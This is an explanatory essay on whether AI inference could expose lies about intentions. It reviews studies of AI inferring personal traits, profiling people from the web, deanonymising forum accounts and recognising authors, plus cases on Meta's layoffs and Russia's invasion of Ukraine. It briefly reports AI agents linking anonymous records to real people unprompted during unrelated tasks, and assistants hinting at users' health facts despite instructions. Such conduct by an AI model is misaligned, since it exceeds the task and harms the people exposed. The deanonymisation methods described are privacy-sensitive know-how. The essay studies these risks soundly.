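# Could AI Inference Make Lying About Intentions Impractical, and What Would Happen to Privacy?

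## The claim that AI will make lying impractical

AI-assisted inference is the use of AI to work out undisclosed facts from available data. For example, AI might infer where someone lives from the way they write, or what a company is preparing from the jobs it stops advertising. Some writers expect technology that reveals what people hide to make lying impractical, including lying about one's plans. Others answer that liars will adapt, or that only a few governments and companies will end up with this power. The dispute draws on the philosophy of lying and the psychology of lie detection, and it bears on what privacy is for.

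A row over layoffs at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, illustrates the terms. On 13 March 2026 the Reuters journalists Paul, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported, from three anonymous sources, that Meta was planning cuts that could reach 20% or more of its nearly 79,000 staff, but had not settled the date or size. A spokesman, Andy Stone, replied, "This is speculative reporting about theoretical approaches." In August a longer Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), reported from internal documents that executives had drawn up a plan in January, code-named Project OT, for layoffs in two waves, in May and November. One human-resources executive had projected cuts at least as large as those of three years earlier, which were roughly 25%. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta then confirmed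 that the project existed, but said that it had not carried out every scenario and had never assumed it would.

Even if a plan existed, the March reply was a lie only if the speaker believed it was false and made it so that others would believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which has four conditions: the person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that other person to take it as true. The statement doesn't have to be false, and nobody has to believe it.

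Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, whether by lying, staying silent, choosing which facts to mention or saying something true but misleading. It has to succeed, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Philosophers call a misleading truth a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

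Stone's words could fit several of these categories. Executives had explored scenarios that included cutting some teams by 60%, and Meta did not carry out all of them, so "theoretical approaches" may have been accurate. If Meta chose the phrase to make readers think no layoffs were coming, and they did think so, it deceived them without lying. If nobody had told Stone about the plan, he neither lied nor deceived anyone. Planning documents alone cannot settle the question, because they record what executives were preparing and not what Stone believed.

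An intention is a plan or aim that a person or organisation has settled on, not a wish or a forecast of what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that even the strongest desire is not an intention, because someone can have a desire without being committed to act on it. Bratman adds that plans are usually partial and that people fill them in as circumstances change. Meta could therefore have intended in March to lay people off without having chosen a number or a date.

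Meta could also drop the plan, and it did. On 18 May, Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) reported that deep cuts were still planned for later in the year, on top of the 10% due that week. The following night, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. Anyone who had told investors in April that Meta was planning a second round would have described the plan accurately, but not what happened that year.

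Reuters got its story from sources and documents. AI-assisted inference would reach the same conclusion without either, perhaps from job listings disappearing from the careers page or from a change in how managers describe their teams.

### Checking the world and checking the mind

An investigator can check a statement against the facts or against what the speaker believes, and the results can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is with his cousins and, to mislead the guards, sends them to the cemetery, where Gris happens to be. Guards who check the facts find that Ibbieta told them the truth, while a perfect mind reader would have found a lie. Conversely, a politician who sincerely but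 wrongly says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has made a false statement without lying.

Statements about intentions are harder to check than either case, because the fact they describe is in somebody's mind. Whether "I plan to stay in this job" is true depends on what the speaker has decided, and until the speaker stays or leaves, there may be little to check it against. Some intentions involve no action for a while. The encyclopedia's entry on intention gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book.

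The claim that lying about intentions will become impractical is stronger for companies and governments than for a private person who has confided in nobody. A company cannot lay off thousands of people without drawing up lists and briefing managers, so much of its plan is written down. An insider can leak those documents, and an analyst may be able to detect the plan's effects.

### Harris's lie detector

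In 2009, answering the website Edge's annual question to its contributors, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris argued that deception may be a worse enemy of human cooperation than violence, since lies shelter everything from infidelity and Ponzi schemes to genocide. He hoped to end deception with lie detectors that could establish whether people were representing their thoughts honestly without having to decode the thoughts themselves. Harris judged this a modest advance on the neuroimaging of the day.

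Harris thought the major change would come once lie detectors were cheap and unobtrusive. Courts and boardrooms would hide them behind the panelling, and people would move in and out of "zones of obligatory candor" as readily as they now enter and leave no-smoking areas. He observed that hardly anyone feels deprived of a freedom by having to wear trousers in a restaurant, and he thought few would miss the freedom to lie in a job interview.

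Harris expected people to know that a detector was in place, or within reach, whenever the stakes were high. He thought this assurance would matter more than constant use of the machines, and that the culture would change profoundly even if the technology fell short of what its makers hoped. He acknowledged that functional MRI might never yield a practical device and that cheap, covert detection might never arrive, but he still considered it safe to say that lying about the most important matters would soon be "a practical impossibility".

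The argument's reliance on people's belief that the detector works is also its greatest weakness. Someone who lies in a monitored room and isn't caught learns that the detector can fail, and will probably tell others. People can overestimate a detector's accuracy for a time, but Harris gave no reason to think that they could do so indefinitely.

### Errors and base rates

Harris accepted that detectors would make mistakes, but answered that courts make them too, and that societies lock people up for decades knowing that some of them are innocent. But courts try people against whom somebody has already gathered evidence, while a detector in every boardroom would test everyone who speaks, and most of what they say is presumably honest.

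The difference matters because of the base rate, the share of a group that has the trait sought, which here means the share of statements that are lies. Take 1,000 statements of which 50 are lies, a base rate of 5%. Suppose that a detector catches 40 of the 50. Its recall, the share of all true cases that it finds, is 80%. Suppose too that it wrongly flags one honest statement in ten, which comes to 95 of the 950. It has now flagged 135 statements, of which 40 are lies, so its precision, the share of its positive findings that are correct, is about 30%. Seven in ten of the statements it flags are honest. The same detector, applied to 1,000 statements of which half are lies, flags 400 lies and 50 honest statements, and its precision is 89%. For a base rate *b*, a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

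precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), how often a test errs depends on its accuracy, the base rate, and the threshold at which the examiner declares a result positive. An examiner who requires stronger signs before calling a statement a lie might catch only 25 of the 50 lies and wrongly flag 19 honest statements, which would raise precision to 57%. The council's conclusions follow the same logic. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) reported that the polygraph did well above chance in investigations of specific events such as crimes, but was too inaccurate for the government to rely on when screening its employees for spies.

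All these figures depend on independent knowledge of which statements were lies. A confession or physical evidence may eventually show whether someone lied about a crime, but often nothing will show whether someone lied about an intention they quietly abandoned.

### The consistency argument

Another argument for the claim relies on records rather than on inferring what the speaker is thinking. People already catch many lies this way. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, reviewed earlier studies that asked people to recall a lie they had caught. Most had found out long after the lie, through a third person, evidence, a confession, or because the lie contradicted something they knew.

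The two psychologists' own test, on 70 students, gave a more mixed result. Among the 26 who described one particular lie, 73% mentioned such outside information when explaining how they had caught it, and 81% mentioned the liar's behaviour. Only 19% had mentioned outside information when asked beforehand how to detect lies in general. The sample is small and the students relied on memory, but the results suggest that evidence from outside the conversation matters more than people think.

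The consistency argument extends this to a world full of sensors. Anyone who acts leaves data behind in payments, phone locations, doorbell cameras and messages. Records of a real event agree with one another because the same event produced them all. A false story has no such common cause, so the liar has to make it agree with every independent record that somebody might consult, for as long as those records are kept. Each new sensor adds records that the story must match, and better analysis can connect records that are far apart in time or place, so fewer lies remain plausible. A large organisation that lies also misleads its own staff, who then make plans based on a distorted picture of reality.

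If a false story has a 90% chance of fitting any one record, it has about a 12% chance of fitting 20 records and about a 0.5% chance of fitting 50. This calculation holds only if the records are independent, so 50 entries in a database that the liar controls count as one record.

Proponents acknowledge that the argument rests on two assumptions. One is that checking a claim takes less work than fabricating a coherent false one. AI helps with both, and MediaPost's *In A World Of Universal Plausible Deniability, Here Come The Trust Titans* argues that it has mainly helped liars. The column describes a talk eight years earlier at NASA's Ames Research Center, where a speaker predicted that AI would make lying impossible within five years. It calls the prediction wildly incorrect, arguing that deepfakes have made lying simple and that honest people may now struggle to prove they are telling the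 truth. Proponents of the consistency argument can fairly reply that forging a video is much easier than also forging the phone location history and bank statement that should go with it. But this reply works only where those other records exist and someone compares them. Proponents concede that lying will stay easy where data is sparse or events are only loosely connected, and a plan that one person has never written down leaves almost no data to check.

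The other assumption is that many independent parties will continue to control the sensors, storage and AI used for checking. An actor who controls most of them can make the records agree with any story it chooses, so its lies will pass the consistency test. Proponents concede that falsehoods could last almost indefinitely under such a monopoly. They also expect that where lying does become difficult, people will instead steer attention toward some true facts and away from others.

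### Five links

Neither Harris nor the consistency argument fully supports the conclusion that lying about intentions will become impractical, meaning that the drawbacks of lying will usually outweigh the benefits. This claim is weaker than saying that lying will become impossible, but it still depends on five conditions.

1. Intentions leave traces. A restructuring plan at Meta generated documents, briefings and frozen vacancies. A decision to leave a spouse may generate nothing for months.

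2. AI systems can get from those traces to the intention accurately. This requires good precision at the base rates of ordinary life, where most people are not hiding the thing in question, and it requires separating a settled plan from a scenario that somebody once put on a slide.

3. Detection changes the incentive to lie. Exposure has to cost the liar something, and the liar has to expect it. Meta's case is hard to read on this point. Favourable sentiment in its staff survey fell from 74% to 55%, as Politis relates, but over a period in which the company also laid people off and tracked their keystrokes, so the fall cannot count as the price of a denial.

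4. Concealment costs more than detection. People who know what gives them away can stop writing it down, or can produce misleading traces on purpose. The claim needs these efforts to be dearer than the analysis that defeats them.

5. Access to inference is wide. Employees, journalists and rival firms must be able to examine a company's statements about as well as the company can examine theirs.

If any of the first four links fails, lying remains practical for at least some people on some subjects. If the last link alone fails, lying becomes impractical only for people whom others can read, and the owners of the instruments can still lie to them.

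## How AI recovers hidden facts from ordinary data

Researchers have mostly tested whether AI systems can recover facts that are already settled, such as where someone lives or who wrote an anonymous post. This is easier than working out intentions. AI systems now do it well and cheaply enough to threaten people who were once safe because investigating them took too much work.

### Inferring traits from text

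Attribute inference means deducing a personal trait, such as location or health, from indirect clues. For years, computer scientists trying to infer an author's age or sex from their writing usually had to build a separate program for each trait and train it on labelled examples. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could infer many traits at once without special training.

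In one paper's example, a Reddit user complains about always getting stuck at an intersection on their commute "waiting for a hook turn". Drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and people usually commute near home, so the user probably lives there. The user also complains about the price of "34d", which looks like a bra size and suggests she is a woman. She remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, and the series first aired in 1990 and 1991, which would put her in her late forties in 2023. Any of these clues could mislead, since people watch repeats and men buy bras as presents. The model therefore combines the clues and gives its three best guesses for each trait, in order of likelihood.

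The researchers tried this on 520 real Reddit profiles and eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, birthplace and income. GPT-4, the best of the nine models tested, was right with its first guess 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate on sex (98%) and least on income (62.5%). When software removed place names and other identifiers from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

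These percentages cover only traits the researchers could infer from the profiles. They read the profiles themselves, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and labelled what they could without asking the Reddit users for the right answers. They labelled 1,184 of a possible 4,160 traits (eight for each of 520 people) and scored the models on the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly certain of. The test measures how closely GPT-4 matches a careful human reader, not how much it could discover about a random person. It matched those readers at about a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed.

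People are poor at noticing what their writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 Americans and asked which of the same eight traits an AI system could infer from each. The participants did only a little better than chance.

Some traits are much easier to recover than others, and the type of data matters too. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could profile speakers from the sound of their voices. Nine openly available models identified the speaker's sex 93% of the time on average, but got age right only 31% of the time, income 26% and education 15%. Results varied widely between models, with the best reaching 61% on income.

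### Collecting scattered facts

An AI system can also learn about someone by gathering scattered public facts. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) treats this aggregation as a separate risk from attribute inference, because the system finds the facts instead of deducing them. The paper describes how ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment on a web page. Websites often ask for a pet's name to verify a customer who has forgotten a password.

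In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI could find out about a person by combining aggregation and inference. With the consent of 30 computer scientists, they gave an AI system each person's name and main affiliation and let it search the web repeatedly, using each new fact to decide what to look for next. The version built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found about 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct. Human experts found about 15, all correct, in 18 minutes. The Gemini version took slightly longer than the experts, but a version built on OpenAI's GPT-4o found about 70 facts in just over five minutes, with similar accuracy. Each profile cost less than $3.

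The researchers chose academics as a worst case because academics publish so much about themselves. An error rate of 7% still leaves six or seven false statements in a file of 96, which could matter a great deal to the person it describes.

### What an assistant's messages give away

An AI assistant that books hotels or answers colleagues for someone can also reveal private facts about them, since many assistants remember the user's past conversations and documents. For *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) invented ten users and added records to their assistants' memories that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or money trouble. Five leading models then answered routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. A separate AI model read only the reply and guessed up to three of the user's private traits. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted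 from its success rate how often it named the same trait when the assistant's memory contained no such records.

When three of the models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) were told not to overshare, they named the sensitive fact outright in fewer than 1% of cases. The guesser still worked it out in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively. In one illustration, an assistant asks a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, which suggests diabetes. Other replies mentioned having to be back before sundown on Friday, or asked for a quiet room with blackout curtains.

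Huang and colleagues counted only cases in which the assistant could have done the task without the clue. For example, it could have asked whether the room had a fridge without mentioning the medicine. However, they generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of them gave the fact away, so a single reply leaks less often than these figures suggest. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer made little difference when it was told not to overshare.

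### Linking accounts to people

Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymised Netflix ratings to public reviews on the film site IMDb. Their method needed tables of films, scores and dates. Forum posts don't come in tables, so most pseudonymous users were safe unless a skilled investigator targeted them.

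*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) showed that AI can identify people directly from their ordinary posts. The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. An AI model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. The researchers then asked an AI agent, a model that can search the web and choose its next steps, to identify the person from the summary.

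The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name in nearly all the other cases, so 90% of the names it gave were correct, a measure called precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users, naming 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers at 90% precision. Without direct identifiers, many of the career posts were generic talk about software jobs.

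When an agent roams the open web, it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. The researchers therefore also built a system that works on a fixed set of profiles, in four stages:

1. Extract. A language model turns a person's posts into a summary of identifying details, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Search. The system compares the summary with all the candidate profiles and shortlists the most similar.
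3. Reason. A language model examines the shortlist and picks the best match, or none.
4. Calibrate. The system scores its confidence in each match, and whoever runs it accepts only matches above a chosen score.

They tested it on 987 LinkedIn profiles, looking for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table gives the recall (here, the share of accounts found) at two levels of precision.

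| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix work | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search followed by reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning matters most when errors have serious consequences. Many programmers have similar careers, so the right account is often on the shortlist but not ranked first, and a similarity score doesn't reliably show whether a match is correct. A language model can detect that two profiles share an unusual combination of details, or that they contradict each other.

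Recall falls as the number of candidates grows, but slowly. For *N* candidates at 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues fitted the line:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 log₁₀ *N*

Each tenfold increase in candidates therefore lowers the figure by about nine percentage points. Extending the line to a million candidates gives 45%, although the researchers tested no more than 89,000.

### How far the results carry over

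Lermen and colleagues tested their system on profiles of people who had linked a forum account to LinkedIn and so were not trying to hide their identity. They acknowledge that these profiles were probably easier to identify than typical pseudonymous ones, even with the identifiers removed, so their recall figures may be too high. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to typical accounts, because a well-calibrated system should decline to answer when the evidence is weak.

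People are also easier to identify when they post more. In another test, the researchers tried to match people's comments in Reddit's main film forum with their comments in smaller film forums, using only their opinions of films. When 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 3% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In both of these matching tests, everyone had an account to find. In practice, many of the people an investigator looks up will have no account on the forum, and any match the system proposes for them is wrong. The base rate matters here as it does for lie detectors, but the formula for precision needs an extra term, because the system can also pick the wrong person when a true match exists. Let *p* be the share of searches that have a true match, *t* the share of those that the system gets right, *w* the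 share of those for which it picks the wrong person, and *g* the share of searches without a match for which it names somebody anyway. Then:

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + *pw* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

The researchers explored this by splitting Reddit users' histories into two parts, a year apart, and trying to match them. They estimated that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, the system could find at least 9% of the matches, with 90% of the accounts it named being correct. That estimate is shaky because it requires the system to name a wrong account in only about one in a million searches without a match, and the researchers ran just 5,000 such searches. If the true error rate in those searches were one in 5,000, only about 4% of the accounts it named would be correct. The results are much better evidence for cases where an investigator already has reason to think the account exists.

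How often AI can identify people from anonymous interviews depends heavily on who is in the sample. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used an AI model to write 822 fake interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best AI agents named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. When Wen and Li went through 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had published without names, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The real figure may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of who took part, but most of these interviewees had probably left less information about themselves online.

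Wen and Li also found that the agents were good at judging their own answers. In the six strongest set-ups, 18% to 45% of all the names the agents proposed were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those they marked as high-confidence. Someone without an answer key can therefore discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only the high-confidence ones. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to individuals unprompted, while doing harmless tasks that did not require it.

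### Recognising an author

AI can identify a writer from text that contains no biographical facts. The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new AI models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In April 2026 she reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words about a foreign television series. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Claude also recognised her in a pupil's progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to do the same. Piper had not enabled Claude's memory, and she got the same result for the television draft through the API and on a friend's computer.

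Others soon repeated the experiment. Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name her, and fewer words of a eulogy for her mother. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities, yet Claude named him from two paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had published almost nothing about.

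It failed with Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. For one of them, though, it guessed two other members of the private chat group the text came from, perhaps because friends pick up each other's phrasing. Results also vary between model versions. One user commenting on the forum post *Claude doesn't know who you are* reported that a later model did worse than Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples.

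These stories probably make the models look better than they are, because writers have less reason to publish the result when Claude fails to recognise them. Some prompts also contained hints. Stevens told Claude that it had identified him before, which suggested an author it could recognise. A reader of Piper's article wondered whether Claude named her because she was known for testing models this way. The models' own explanations are little help, because Piper found that they were often nonsense.

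A much larger test suggests that models really can identify authors from their writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, without web access or a list of possible authors. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

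Accuracy depended on how much of the author's writing the model had seen in training. When a model was asked how familiar it was with a person, its answer predicted whether it could recognise that person's work. People who review for a large conference have usually published papers, and the Reddit users were unusually active, so neither figure applies to someone who rarely posts.

Identifying an anonymous writer is much easier with a list of suspects. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi found that Claude named him about half the time from short messages to friends, which he had translated from Finnish. When he gave it a list of about 20 Finns to choose from, the task became trivial. An employer reading an anonymous staff survey has a list like that. AI companies can also try to identify who wrote anonymised prompts, and rewriting the text does little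 to stop them, according to *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026).

### The price of finding out

Practical obscurity is the protection information has when finding or combining it takes too much time or money. Pseudonymous forum users have long relied on it. An investigator could have read ten years of someone's posts and worked out who they were, but hardly anybody was worth the effort. Lermen and colleagues conclude that this protection no longer holds. Like Staab and colleagues, they attribute the change mainly to lower cost, because their system relies on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise.

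If an investigator needed two hours per account, working through 89,000 Hacker News users would take 178,000 hours, or roughly a century of full-time work. AI agents could attempt them all for between $89,000 and $356,000, at $1 to $4 each. A large company could afford that, and so could a government that wanted to identify its critics. A stalker trying to identify one user would pay only a few dollars.

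Checking the AI's answers still takes work. When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews, it proposed names for 11. The researchers had to check each name against the transcript by hand, and two didn't fit. Anyone who wants to sack or prosecute a person needs that check, but a harasser may not bother.

Lower cost explains less of what happened to Piper, because few human readers could name a writer from 125 words, however much they were paid, unless they already knew the writer's work well. AI may have added a new ability to identify people who have published a great deal, as well as making identification cheaper.

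### Settled facts and open plans

In all these tests, the AI system guessed at facts that already existed, such as a person's birthplace, employer or posting history, and researchers could usually check the guess against a profile or a list of authors. AI-assisted inference is therefore well suited to exposing lies about who someone is and what they have done. It could catch a job applicant who hides a former employer, or an author who praises their own book under another name.

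AI that identifies pseudonymous writers can also expose a lie about someone's plans, if the person has written the plan down somewhere. For example, an engineer might tell her manager that she is happy in her job, but write on a forum under a pseudonym that she will resign in March. Anyone who uses AI to connect the account to her name has caught her in a lie, but the AI system inferred only her identity, because she disclosed the plan herself. If she had merely asked the forum about rents in another city, the same system might recover her name, her profession and where she lives now. Her question would still leave it unclear whether she had decided to leave, was curious, or was asking for a friend.

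## From facts about people to what they intend

The engineer who asks a forum about rents in another city may not have decided anything yet, and no AI system can infer a decision she hasn't made, however much data it has.

Even a decision she has made may be conditional. She might plan to resign only if another firm offers her a job. Intentions also change, as Meta's did when Zuckerberg called off the November layoffs, so a correct inference can become outdated within days.

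People don't always know what they intend either. Psychiatric News described experiments in which the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes asked people to make simple free choices, such as whether to press a left or a right button. He found changes in brain activity that predicted the choice up to seven seconds before they acted. Someone questioned during those seconds might sincerely say they were undecided.

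An investigator can try to get around these problems by forecasting from past behaviour, by looking for preparations, or by measuring the brain.

### Predicting choices from past behaviour

The Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017 and published in 2020, tested how well data about people's past predicts what happens to them. It drew on a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years from a child's birth. According to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the organisers gave researchers data on 2,121 families to build models, used 530 more for feedback, and kept back 1,591 for the final test. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. They submitted 160 models, and according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025)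 all of them did poorly.

The organisers scored each model against the crude method of guessing the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best models scored around 0.2 on several outcomes, which means their typical error was only about 11% smaller than that of guessing the average. It suggests two reasons: families went through shocks between the data and the outcome that no survey had recorded, and the outcomes were noisy and sometimes rare. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) extended the exercise from six outcomes to hundreds, and the models again predicted poorly.

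These results provide little direct evidence about intentions, because they concern outcomes people don't plan, such as falling behind on the rent. Research on digital twins is more relevant. A digital twin is a language model made to answer as a particular person would. Researchers usually give the model a transcript of an interview with the person, or the person's answers to a long survey, then ask it questions that the person has answered separately.

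*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes some of the best results, from twins based on interviews. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked participants the same questions again two weeks later and used their consistency as the yardstick:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin gets right / share the person repeats

If someone repeats 80% of their answers when asked again, a twin that gets 60% of them right scores 0.75. The interview-based twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and 0.86 when they were also given the person's survey answers. But twins given only demographic details such as age and sex scored 0.74, so much of the accuracy came from knowing what sort of person was answering. The interview-based twins did worst on economic games, where people make choices about money,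 scoring 0.66, though scores on different kinds of test are hard to compare. These games are the closest of the tests to real decisions.

Other researchers have found weaker results. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their human counterparts across many topics, using an analysis fixed in advance. The twins captured how individuals think only minimally better than personas that contained no information about those individuals, and were slightly better at ranking people against one another. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' answers and were more rational and better informed.

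In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), researchers tried to improve the twins by choosing the evidence more carefully. Their system reads the question, works out what the answer might depend on, and searches the person's earlier answers for that information. In 600 test cases with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 57% to 62% in one round of the survey and from 56% to 63% in another.

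A model can also look accurate even if it infers little about any individual. Most people score near the middle on a personality test, so a model that predicts an average score for everybody will make small errors. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' predictions stayed close to what would be expected of people in general, even when the models were given the person's own writing. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and larger, newer models may do better.

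Even a much better twin wouldn't expose lies about plans, because it is designed to give the answer the person would give. If an employee says on every staff survey that he intends to stay, an accurate twin will give the same answer, whether or not it is true.

A model that forecasts behaviour instead of answers has a different problem, which is that people don't always do what they intended when they were asked. Suppose it predicts that 100 employees who have told their managers they plan to stay will leave within a year, and 70 of them do. Perhaps only 15 of those 70 had decided to go when they spoke to their managers, and the rest left after a later job offer or a quarrel. Perhaps 5 of the 30 who stayed had also meant to leave, then changed their minds. The forecast would be useful, and right 70% of the time, but only 20 of the 100 employees lied, so its precision as a lie detector would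 be 20%. The employer couldn't calculate that precision, because no record shows when each person decided.

### Traces of preparation

A plan that needs many people's help is harder to hide. In late 2021, American and British intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, though Russia denied it. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation, draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders to reconstruct how the agencies knew.

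The most obvious evidence was tens of thousands of troops moving towards the border, partly visible on commercial satellite images. The agencies also intercepted military communications. None mentioned an invasion, but some concerned actions that made little sense without one. Russia was building up its reserves, and pro-Russian groups inside Ukraine were doing groundwork that could support an attack. In January 2022 the Americans learned more specific details, including a planned airborne landing at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv and a plot to assassinate President Volodymyr Zelensky.

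This was strong evidence of a plan, but the agencies had no solid proof that President Vladimir Putin had decided to carry it out. CIA director William Burns spoke to Putin by telephone in November 2021 and came home with a gut feeling that Putin would invade.

An earlier alarm shows how hard such judgements are to check, because a warning can change the intention it describes. In the spring of 2021 Russian troops had also massed near Ukraine, and American intelligence suggested that Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action. President Joe Biden telephoned him and proposed a summit. The speech was fairly mild, and a day later the army announced that its exercises were over. Putin might have dropped a plan, postponed it or never had one for that spring. The CIA never established when he made up his mind, though some of its analysts later settled on the first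 half of 2020.

The Americans and British decided to publish much of what they knew. In December 2021, as RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* recounts, The Washington Post reported American intelligence that Russia planned an offensive for early 2022 with 100 battalion tactical groups and an estimated 175,000 troops. According to Euronews (2022), the two governments also published maps of the expected invasion and possible dates for it.

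Many of the people they tried to warn didn't believe them. French and German intelligence agencies thought the troops were a bluff to pressure Ukraine. Zelensky told Ukrainians in January to calm down and not to stock up on food and matches, partly because he feared that panic would wreck the economy. Poland's agencies accepted the warning only in the last two weeks before the attack. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service flew to Kyiv the evening before it, and Polish officers had to help get him out.

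Several sceptics remembered the faulty intelligence that the United States had used to justify invading Iraq in 2003, and the Americans often hid where their new information came from, to protect their sources. Europeans also doubted that Putin would attempt something so likely to fail. Taipei Times reports a Russian estimate that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight. That estimate was far too low, but even 10% meant some 4 million people, and the Europeans thought the Russian force was much too small to deal with them. France's ambassador to Ukraine said that his side had the same information about the troops, "but we differed in our analysis of what was in Putin's head."

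A British defence official put the disagreement down to starting points. The French and Germans asked why Putin would invade, and the British asked why he wouldn't. Probability theory shows how much this can matter:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if Putin means to invade than if he is bluffing. Suppose the build-up was five times more probable if he meant to invade. An analyst who had thought invasion and bluff equally likely should now put the chance of invasion at 83%. One who had started at 5% should put it at 21%, and could reasonably still think he was bluffing. More data about troop numbers would help only if a bluffer would be unlikely to produce it.

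The Europeans correctly judged that Putin's invasion plan was bad, while the Americans and British were right that he would invade but expected Russia to win quickly. An analyst had to work out Putin's beliefs, including the false ones, to infer what he intended. A system built on the assumption that people choose sensibly will miss the plans of someone who is badly informed.

Testing Russian officials for lies would have revealed little about the planned invasion of Ukraine, because Putin told few officials about it. Two well-connected Russian sources said that foreign minister Sergei Lavrov, spokesman Dmitry Peskov and Dmitry Kozak, who handled negotiations with Ukraine, did not know what Putin was planning. Kozak spoke often to Zelensky's chief of staff, who thought a full invasion unthinkable. If Kozak reassured him, Kozak was most likely sincere. A perfect lie detector would have cleared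 Kozak and made the Ukrainians more confident in their mistaken belief that Russia would not launch a full invasion.

The preparations revealed the plan because they involved so many people. As The Intercept (2022) explains, each order Putin issued meant notifying more officials, who had to notify others in turn. Most of them could expose the plan without knowing its goal, by moving fuel or calling up reservists where somebody could see it.

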